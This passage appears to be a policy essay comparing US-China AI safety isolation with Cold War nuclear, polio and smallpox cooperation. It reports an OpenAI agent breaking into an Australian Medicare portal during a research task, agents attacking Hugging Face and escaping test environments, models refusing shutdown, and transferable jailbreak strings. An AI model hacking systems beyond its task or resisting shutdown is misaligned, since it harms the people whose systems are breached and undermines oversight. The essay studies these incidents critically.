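| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | D |
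| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The three highest-graded companies are all Western, but xAI and Meta scored no better than Z.ai and DeepSeek. The two American companies can hire engineers from Anthropic or OpenAI and meet their staff at conferences in California. If isolation were the main reason for the low Chinese grades, xAI and Meta should have scored noticeably better. The institute warned in an earlier edition that its grading favors publishing and self-regulation, which are less common in China, where companies answer more to the state.

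### What Chinese institutions publish

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross, for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. None of the Chinese and American models tested for a companion report crossed a red line. American companies use similar thresholds for much the same dangers. However, the laboratory doesn't control DeepSeek or Alibaba, so its framework is little evidence of what those companies do before releasing a model.

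On 14 September 2026, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether AI development will outrun human prediction and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already noted growing concern about loss of control and misuse of open models in version 2.0. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to that version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

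An appendix on AI agents is the most practical part. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, compares its rules to a personnel department's. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk actions, and when the operator retires an agent, someone must cancel its credentials and stop any processes it left running. The framework also discusses models that have refused to shut down.

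Some of what it covers, including threats to ideological security and damage to cultural diversity, has no American equivalent. It also classifies supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. A government may reasonably worry about its chip supply, but calling this AI safety makes it harder to separate safety talks from trade talks.

### What isolation could explain

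The broader list of dangers comes from Chinese politics and regulation, since more contact with Americans wouldn't stop the Chinese government from worrying about ideology. Regulation probably also explains part of the difference in what companies publish. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* describes a Chinese system of legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A company that shows its test results to a regulator has less need to show them to the public. Outsiders can't tell whether companies that publish fewer tests also run fewer.

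Companies choose whether to release a model openly, and so without their filters. Money and computing power also matter, because testing takes staff and chips that a company could otherwise use for its next model, and Chinese companies have far fewer chips.

Isolation is most plausible as an explanation for weak resistance to tricks like the one CAISI used. Engineers take the unpublished details of a defence with them when they change jobs, and they do so more easily within California than between California and Hangzhou. But xAI and Meta are reasons to be cautious even about this explanation.

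Chinese and American views of AI risk have stayed fairly close. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Outlook India that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study describes the creation of China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. TC260 published its framework in both Chinese and English, so American engineers can borrow its rules for retiring agents.

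### The Medicare incident

When an AI agent does damage abroad, the incident shows how quickly warnings cross borders. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and read internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had reached personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

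Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the email |
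| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |

OpenAI didn't notice for almost eight weeks that its agent had broken into an Australian Medicare portal, and it took another four weeks to tell Australia. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian agency hadn't noticed the break-in either, and OpenAI's message took nine days to reach the people in charge.

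The twelve-week delay came from poor monitoring, a company's preference for having the whole story before telling anyone, a badly chosen address and a slow bureaucracy. Hostility between nations played no part, because Australia is one of the United States' closest allies, so twelve weeks is a useful baseline. If an American company takes 14 weeks to tell Beijing about a similar break-in, hostility might account for the extra two. Suspicion could also lengthen the last stage, since Chinese officials who received an unexpected email from OpenAI about a hole in their server might well mistake it for an attack.

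OpenAI also failed to catch its own earlier incident in time. It discovered the June break-in while reviewing old activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If its engineers had noticed in June that an agent with a harmless research task would hack a server to get an answer, they would have had about three weeks to tighten their controls before the larger attack. This resembles the Leningrad accident more than a failure to share information between Washington and Beijing.

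News of the agents still reached China without any official exchange. According to Outlook India, Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. This fairly describes the Hugging Face attack. Public news is enough to alert a regulator, but an engineer would need more detail, which the planned American-Chinese incident line might provide.

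Australia responded with a plan to make warnings compulsory. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a deadline for reporting harm caused by AI. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Until the law changes, companies may decide whether to disclose such a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Such a rule would probably have helped Australia more than better relations with the United States, which were already good. But it could only have shortened the four-week delay after OpenAI noticed the break-in, unless it also required companies to monitor their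 agents more closely.

### The argument for variety

People who accept all this can still argue that separate development has an advantage. If every company protects its models in the same way, an attack that works on one will work on all of them. Soviet reactors had a similar weakness, because every RBMK had the same faulty control rods. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of odd text that made small open models answer dangerous requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models that the researchers could not inspect.

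Whether a variety of safeguards makes the world safer depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose an American and a Chinese company each protect a model, and a good safeguard fails 10% of the time. If they share one safeguard, both models fail together. If they develop separate ones, the failures may be independent, but isolation may also make each safeguard worse, failing 30% of the time.

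| Safeguards | Both models fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One shared, fails 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |
| Two separate, each fails 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Two separate, each fails 30% | 9% | 51% |

If one working model can contain the damage, for example by helping defenders repair networks attacked using the other, the relevant column is "both models fail". Separate safeguards are then safer, though only narrowly when isolation has made each of them three times as likely to fail. If a single failure is enough to cause the harm, as when one model teaches a terrorist to make a pathogen, separate safeguards are worse even when isolation hasn't weakened them, and much worse when it has. The most feared misuses are mostly of this second kind, because an attacker can pick whichever model fails.

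The table is also accurate only if separate safeguards fail independently, and they often don't. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. They ran each version a million times and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, because people find the same things difficult. American and Chinese developers have read the same papers and use similar training methods, and if the accusations about copying are right, some Chinese models learned directly from American ones. Developers in both countries may therefore already have much of the vulnerability that comes with sharing but only part of the benefit.

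Variety is a good argument against a single worldwide safeguard, but developers can exchange warnings without losing that variety. WANO's members run reactors of very different designs, and none had to adopt another country's design to read its incident reports. A developer can tell a rival how an agent escaped and let the rival decide how to prevent another escape.

### Data that would decide it

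Researchers could measure the effect of isolation by recording how many months American and Chinese developers took to fix individual flaws. They would include some flaws whose discoverers published both the problem and a remedy, and others that were shared only among American companies, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum. If Chinese companies fixed the published flaws as quickly as American ones but were slower with the private ones, isolation would be the most likely cause. If they were equally slow with both, the cause would more likely be money, regulation or lack of interest. American companies outside the forum would be a useful check, because they also miss the private warnings but are not separated from the forum's members by national rivalry. The members would have to release the dates, which they could do a year or two later at little risk.

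To test the argument for variety, a laboratory in a third country, such as Singapore, could try the same few thousand attacks on American and Chinese models. It should compare open models with open ones and run them all without outside filters. If an attack that defeats one American model is more likely to defeat another American model than a Chinese one, separate development has produced some variety. If nationality makes no difference to which attacks succeed, there is little variety for secrecy to protect.

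Incident counts would eventually help show whether developing AI in isolation makes it less safe. China already has some reporting rules, and Australia plans to legislate on reporting in 2027. But raw totals would mislead, because a country that looks harder for incidents finds more. Researchers would also need to know how much people use each system and whether an incident repeated one that had already happened elsewhere. The share of repeats is the most useful number, since a developer who had heard about the earlier failure might have prevented the repeat. Counting repeats across American and Chinese reports would require access to both countries' files.

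## Nuclear rivals who shared safety knowledge

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of whether enemies can share safety knowledge than the power stations run by WANO's members. Each side built its weapons to destroy the other, and much of the knowledge needed to make them safe is closely related to the knowledge needed to make them work. The United States has nevertheless shared weapons safety knowledge with the Soviet Union and Russia and, to a smaller extent, with China.

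### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, even someone who has stolen it and knows how to fire it. The earliest links were little more than combination locks on the firing system. Later ones encrypt some of the settings the weapon needs to detonate properly, and may wreck it if someone tries to bypass the lock.

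In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft. American officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

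A Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war just as easily as an American one, so Washington had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in general terms in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. According to some accounts, American and Soviet scientists also discussed them privately. The Americans kept secret the circuit designs, the codes and how the locks fitted inside warheads. Soviet engineers could use the general idea to design locks for their own weapons without showing the Americans anything.

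Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Some credit the American disclosure with prompting the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. Others point out that Soviet leaders themselves feared disobedient officers and already kept many warheads in separate storage under special units, so their engineers might have developed coded locks on their own. Soviet records that could settle the question are mostly closed. The episode is good evidence that a government can explain a safety idea to an enemy with little harm to itself, but weaker evidence that the explanation made the enemy safer.

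### When explaining a technique reveals the weapon

In a 2024 study, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared how the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. One side can describe a simple technique in general terms and leave the other to apply it. A complex technique requires specialists from both countries to work together closely, which risks exposing sensitive information about each side's weapons.

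One-point safety is a good example of a complex technique. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which compresses the nuclear core. The weapon is one-point safe if an accidental detonation at any single point in that explosive, such as in a plane crash, produces no significant nuclear yield. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that by 1994 his laboratory suspected Chinese weapons lacked this protection. The requirement is easy to state, but helping a Chinese engineer meet it would have meant discussing how the explosive compresses the core, which a designer also needs to know to build a smaller or more powerful warhead.

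Help with locks can also be too sensitive to share. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory Hecker later led, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts asked for help with PALs. Agnew supported the request, but the Department of Energy said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty bans assistance to countries without nuclear weapons, and China had had them since 1964. Ding's argument suggests a better reason for caution. The locks had become more sophisticated by 1982, and practical help with fitting them would have revealed more than the kind of general explanation McNaughton gave in public. The department could still have offered China that kind of explanation. By 1994 Hecker's laboratory thought Russia might have provided the help instead.

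### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified it for 16 years, mainly because they couldn't agree on how to check the size of an explosion. Successive American presidents held that distant instruments couldn't show whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986) reported that a group of American scientists left for Kazakhstan in July 1986 to set up earthquake-measuring equipment near the main Soviet test site, hoping to show that checking was possible.

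In December 1987 the two governments went further and agreed to hold joint tests of 100 to 150 kilotons at each other's sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Soviet side preferred to measure seismic waves, which an explosion sends through the ground much as an earthquake does. But the same explosion produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others.

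The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable buried within 10 or 15 yards of the bomb (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and instruments send pulses along it to measure how much is left. The faster the cable shortens, the bigger the explosion. The method avoids the uncertainty about distant rock but requires foreigners to dig a hole beside a live nuclear weapon.

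The Joint Verification Experiment began in Nevada on 17 August 1988 with a bomb called Kearsarge. Seven leading Soviet scientists watched from the control room with Hecker, who worried that the bomb might fizzle, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*. The second explosion was at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan the following month. Both teams measured the yield at both sites. The Americans flew heavy equipment to Kazakhstan, including 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX gear in one shipment, and the Soviets let them drill with their own rig. The Nevada test alone cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to an American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

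Neither country had to reveal how its bomb worked, because the other could learn little about the design from the size of the explosion. The rules the two sides later adopted for such measurements also let the host install devices that stopped the visitors' cables from picking up signals from the weapon. The Reagan administration was open about its own interest in the tests. On the day of the first one, the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

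The comparison helped negotiators agree on how to check yields, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. There was little testing left for it to limit, because the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test that October and the United States stopped in 1992. The personal contacts mattered for longer. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists in Nevada, says in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* that the experiment's main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications" with American nuclear physicists. In 1992 he became Russia's minister of atomic energy, which gave him considerable say over whether those contacts continued.

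### Russian and American laboratories after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and little money to pay the people who looked after it. Soviet security had relied on armed guards, closed cities and fear of the police. It was less effective at detecting employees who stole small amounts of material. American officials worried that someone would steal the material or that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad.

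In 1991, Congress created a program named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to help the former Soviet states secure their weapons. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. The scientists started with joint experiments in basic physics because he considers that the best way to build trust. They then moved on to protecting nuclear material. American specialists helped Russian sites set up radiation detectors at exits, instruments for measuring the contents of sealed containers, and computer records of where everything should be. Sites can use such equipment to detect missing uranium, but it doesn't help anyone design a bomb. At the end of 1994, the two governments signed an agreement that allowed limited exchanges on the safety of the warheads themselves.

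Hecker credits the American programs with helping Russia avoid a "nuclear security nightmare". Nobody is known to have stolen a Russian warhead, and most of the known thefts of bomb material, involving up to a few kilograms, date from the early 1990s, which is consistent with his view. But Hecker helped lead the work, so he has reason to judge it favorably. Russian wages and policing also recovered in the 2000s, which may have reduced theft too, and nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without American help.

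The cooperation weakened as Russia's economy recovered and it grew less willing to let Americans into its sites. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted its laboratories' contacts with Russian ones, and by the end of that year Russia had refused most further joint work on securing its nuclear material. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research. The break followed a conflict over territory, not any known misuse of what the laboratories had shared.

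### The exchange with China

Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, at first mainly for its basic physics. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University, brought weapons scientists there in 1988, including Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. In 1990 the Chinese let a group of five Americans into Lop Nur, although they knew that three of them worked in intelligence. When Yang's colleagues asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

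Hecker went to China twice in 1994 and proposed cooperation on basic science, nuclear materials and weapons safety, much as in Russia. Washington approved a narrower program. Officials from six government bodies supervised it and limited it to subjects such as protecting nuclear material, verifying agreements and controlling exports. Joint projects began in 1997. Their high point was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where specialists from both countries showed Chinese officials how to combine detectors, locks and records into one system for guarding nuclear material.

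The caution had some basis. During the week of Hecker's October 1994 visit to the weapons laboratory at Mianyang, its scientists tested a bomb at Lop Nur without telling him. His hosts had said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. In a later history, Harvard researcher Hui Zhang found that this test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. Another test, in July 1996, did involve a safer explosive, so the hosts' explanation was partly true. An American could hardly have helped with the program's safety work without also helping with the rest of it.

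The two sides also had different interests. Hu Side, who headed the Mianyang laboratory from 1994, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The laboratory's main job was maintaining weapons without testing them, and Hu was far more interested in basic science.

### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had details of several American warheads, including the W88, which American submarines carry. Investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. In 1998 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, began examining whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, and that October it started investigating the laboratories too. The Cox Report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information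 on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

The New York Times reported in March that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later, the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked there. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling restricted data but never with espionage. He spent nine months in custody, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge apologised to him. The Times later acknowledged that it had trusted government sources too much in its coverage.

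By then the exchange had ended. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified information on American warheads through espionage, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up some of China's weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Scholars at Stanford University judged that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions.

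None of this showed that secrets had leaked through the laboratory exchange. The W88 document dated from 1988, years before the official program existed. But earlier scientific contact had caused a leak. Peter Lee, a physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty in 1997 to disclosing classified information about laser research to Chinese scientists during a 1985 visit, when he worked at Los Alamos. Hecker says the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven, which is fair for the W88 but too broad if it covers Peter Lee's case. The Jeremiah panel, which confirmed the spying, still urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories rather than abandon them.

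Ethnicity played a part in the investigation. The Energy Department proposed starting the search for the leak's source with Americans of Chinese descent who had worked on the relevant weapons. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that Wen Ho Lee's ethnicity was a major reason investigators singled him out. A Justice Department review rejected the charge of racial bias but found that the inquiry had wrongly narrowed the search to Los Alamos and to Lee. Hecker regards Lee's security violations as "egregious", but Lee may have committed them and still been the wrong suspect in the W88 leak.

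The evidence that ethnic suspicion ended the exchange is much weaker. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that cooperation could resume if a senior American official wrote to General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's weapons research. The letter had to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Neither condition concerned Lee. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not the claim of mutual benefit. After several attempts, he told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

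Qian wouldn't give way because the Cox Report had humiliated him and his colleagues. Many people in China believed it and concluded that their celebrated bomb-makers were thieves. Hecker heard this from the scientists, so it may not be the government's whole reason. But it fits the demand, which is hard to explain as a security measure. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchange, but his administration didn't sign such a letter either.

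### Why spying did not end the Russian exchange

Soviet spying on Los Alamos had been far worse. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years, and in 2001 it arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for the same crime. Work with the Russian laboratories continued after both arrests, so evidence of spying alone can't explain why the Chinese exchange stopped.

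Several factors explain the difference better than race does, though race remains a possible explanation. American officials thought Russian uranium might reach terrorists within months, whereas Hecker found no turmoil in China comparable to Russia's. Americans could also expect to learn as much from Russian weapons scientists as they taught them, because the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and about 45 by China. Party politics mattered too, because Republicans could use the Cox Report against President Clinton's policy of engagement with China.

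Evidence of spying was a good reason to tighten controls on the exchange with China, but the exchange ended completely only because of an accusation that went beyond the evidence. Wounded pride on both sides then kept the two governments from resuming it. This supports the argument that hostile framing can itself do damage, though the hostility was mostly between states.

The break didn't end all nuclear cooperation. American laboratories kept working with China's civilian institutes and helped improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. A nuclear security training centre that the two countries had planned together opened outside Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes the weapons laboratories eventually learned some of the same methods from their civilian colleagues. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker,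 2023) describes how Stanford kept working unofficially with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. Rivalry had derailed official talks on nuclear security by July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, but NTI was still holding unofficial talks at the training centre.

China's weapons laboratories also worked with Russia's, mainly on science relevant to weapons rather than on security. The American withdrawal therefore cut them off from American knowledge about security, but they still had Russia as a partner. Hecker's account also supports American caution, however. He thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories organised research than in particular secrets, and the Mianyang laboratory later rebuilt itself along American lines. The broad scientific cooperation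 he had hoped for would probably have sped this up. But Washington had approved only a narrower exchange on guarding nuclear material, which carried much less risk, and both countries lost that exchange when the United States withdrew.

### What carries over to software

Enemies have found it easiest to share ideas that the other side could apply by itself. This carries over well to AI. An American company could tell a Chinese one that an agent should need a person's approval before it changes its own permissions, without either showing the other any code. Ding considers whether AI could have permissive action links. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can lock it fairly securely. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has the lock and can remove it, whereas a thief who tampers with a warhead may destroy it.

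Secrets are much more dangerous to lose when they are software. Even with details of the W88 warhead, China's engineers still needed plutonium, factories and explosive tests to build one, and Hecker thinks the small number of Chinese tests limits the country's warheads even now. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model at full strength as soon as they have enough chips. An AI exchange therefore needs a stricter separation than the nuclear laboratories had, with safety specialists meeting well away from the weights. Easy copying also helps the exchange, since a company can send a safety test abroad in seconds, without a drilling rig or a military transport plane.

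Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for cooperation on AI safety. Its most useful feature was that both sides measured the same event, which is harder to arrange for software. Unlike an explosion, which has one yield, a model may be dangerous in one language and harmless in another. A developer could also let inspectors test one version and then release a different one. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show whether two copies are identical, but inspectors would still need a way to check which copy the developer is running.

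Trust took a long time to build. The first Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos 19 years before the joint projects began, while AI companies replace their best models within months. AI researchers have a head start, since many of them studied or worked together before relations worsened. RAND concludes from the PAL case that contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to begin such contact before an emergency.

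Political protection matters as much for AI safety work as for nuclear safety work. Reagan and Gorbachev personally backed the Joint Verification Experiment, and Congress paid for the work in Russia. The Chinese exchange relied on a few sympathetic officials, and the most important of them, Charles Curtis of the Energy Department, left in 1997, two years before the crisis. American and Chinese companies will almost certainly accuse each other of stealing AI models again. If their governments want safety work to survive these accusations, they could agree in advance to continue it during investigations and suspend only the projects involved in a suspected leak.

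## Medicine, space and physics across hostile borders

Scientists from countries hostile to each other have also worked together on vaccines, spacecraft and particle physics, where less of the knowledge has military uses than in nuclear weapons laboratories. Some of these projects continued through invasions, while others ended even though nobody had leaked anything.

### The polio trials

In 1955 the United States approved Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained killed virus. Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, believed a weakened live virus would protect people better and more cheaply. The live virus could spread from vaccinated children to others and immunise them, but it might recover its strength as it spread. Sabin needed to test it on millions of people to find out, but too many Americans had already had Salk's vaccine.

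The Soviet Union had many unvaccinated children and 17,000 to 22,000 polio cases a year between 1955 and 1958, according to *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023). In early 1956 three Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoly Smorodintsev, toured American laboratories, and Albert Sabin visited theirs that June. The FBI and the State Department approved. *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) recounts that the Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help someone make biological weapons. The U.S. government allowed the exchange but reviewed it piece by piece. Smirnova found that Sabin reported his conversations to the Army and needed the Defense Department's permission to send virus strains to Chumakov.

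Smorodintsev began by vaccinating 67 children in 1957 and had reached 20,000 people by the end of 1958. Chumakov then vaccinated far more people. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (Chumakov, Voroshilova and colleagues, 1961) reported 15.2 million vaccinations in 1959 and more than 77 million in 1960.

In Scientific American's *Revealed*, Chumakov's son says that health officials refused to allow the large trials, so his father used a Kremlin telephone to get verbal consent from Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the party leadership. There was probably more paperwork than the family's account suggests, because Chumakov cabled Sabin in December 1958 that he had all the permits. Some of the officials' resistance was unrelated to the Cold War, since inspectors had found live virus earlier in 1958 in a batch of supposedly killed vaccine from Chumakov's institute.

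But national suspicion was strong too. A Hungarian doctor who visited Moscow met Soviet virologists who thought the vaccine might be an American plot to kill millions of Soviet children. They pointed out that the Americans hadn't tried it on their own population. In June 1959 the newspaper Izvestia blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and gave the impression that Smorodintsev had invented the vaccine. Sabin protested by telegram, Chumakov publicly supported him within days, and Soviet delegates apologised at a session of the World Health Organization (WHO).

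Many American scientists didn't believe the Soviet results. In 1959 the WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist at Yale, to the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia for seven weeks. She judged the vaccine safe and the monitoring of polio cases sound, but thought it too early to say how well the vaccine worked. A Yale colleague had suggested her for the job, so the assessment came from someone the American sceptics had reason to trust. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1962.

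The exchange of safety information was still incomplete. Smorodintsev told a virologist from Belfast that one vaccinated child had become paralysed, though he thought the child had caught polio beforehand. At the health ministry, he said the vaccine was safe. Sabin learned of the case from a private letter by the Belfast virologist. Scientists acknowledged only in the early 1960s that the vaccine itself occasionally causes paralysis. The Soviet system allowed quick early trials in Leningrad orphanages, where there were no parents to object, which also made it easier to keep quiet about a failure.

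### Smallpox as a common enemy and a weapon

The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from neighbouring countries. At the WHO's 1958 assembly in Minneapolis, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating the disease everywhere. Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, notes that his was the first Soviet delegation to the assembly since the WHO's founding ten years earlier. Zhdanov flattered his hosts by quoting Thomas Jefferson on the promise of vaccination. He also offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot climates.

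Most of the opposition was about money. In 1966 delegates approved $2.4 million a year by the slimmest margin ever, according to the World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016), and that wasn't enough to buy all the vaccine. The British delegate had wanted to spend no more than $1 million.

Historians still disagree about how much credit each country deserves for eradicating smallpox. American accounts often begin in the mid-1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson backed the campaign and the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson took charge of it at the WHO. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object that this leaves out years of work by other countries. India and Pakistan had already run pilot campaigns, and by 1962 countries had used about 27 million donated doses. The National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*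 credits the Soviet Union with donating more than 80% of the vaccine needed, though India and other affected countries later made much of their own.

CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes how Cold War rivalry first kept the United States and the Soviet Union apart, then helped the campaign by giving each a reason to show the world what it could do. The campaign also offered the United States some relief from the damage that Vietnam had done to its reputation. In the mid-1960s, smallpox was still killing roughly two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO's assembly celebrated the end of the disease in May 1980.

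During the same years the Soviet Union was turning smallpox into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme, defected to the United States. In 1992 he revealed that the programme had developed a highly lethal strain and secretly stored a large amount, as Slair recounts on the history website Not Even Past. He later wrote that the strain came from India, where Soviet specialists had been helping to eradicate the disease. Igor Domaradsky, another scientist in the programme, wrote that Zhdanov himself had chaired a secret council overseeing its research. Some specialists think Alibek exaggerated the programme's achievements, but few doubt that it existed.

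The programme also gave Soviet officials a reason to hide a smallpox outbreak from the WHO, which was trying to trace every outbreak in the world to eradicate the disease. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and killed three. The authorities sealed off the town and vaccinated its inhabitants but didn't tell the WHO. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002. A former Soviet health official said a weapons test on a nearby island had caused it, though some researchers think a natural source is possible.

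The joint campaign probably gave the weapons scientists little technical help, except perhaps the Indian strain. They already had the virus, and Soviet laboratories already knew how to freeze-dry vaccine, a technique that can also preserve germs for weapons. The campaign's success helped them more, because countries stopped vaccinating and their populations slowly lost immunity. The WHO's inspectors looked for sick people rather than weapons laboratories, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no inspections.

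The campaign's main research centres were in Moscow and Atlanta, and Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side suspected the other's research might serve weapons. He adds that smallpox was an unlikely weapon for many technical reasons. Sandakhchiev ran Vector, a Siberian institute that, according to Alibek, had worked on the smallpox weapon. Horstmann's visit had settled doubts about polio because she could inspect what mattered, but nobody could do the same for smallpox research in closed Soviet laboratories.

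### From Apollo-Soyuz to the space station

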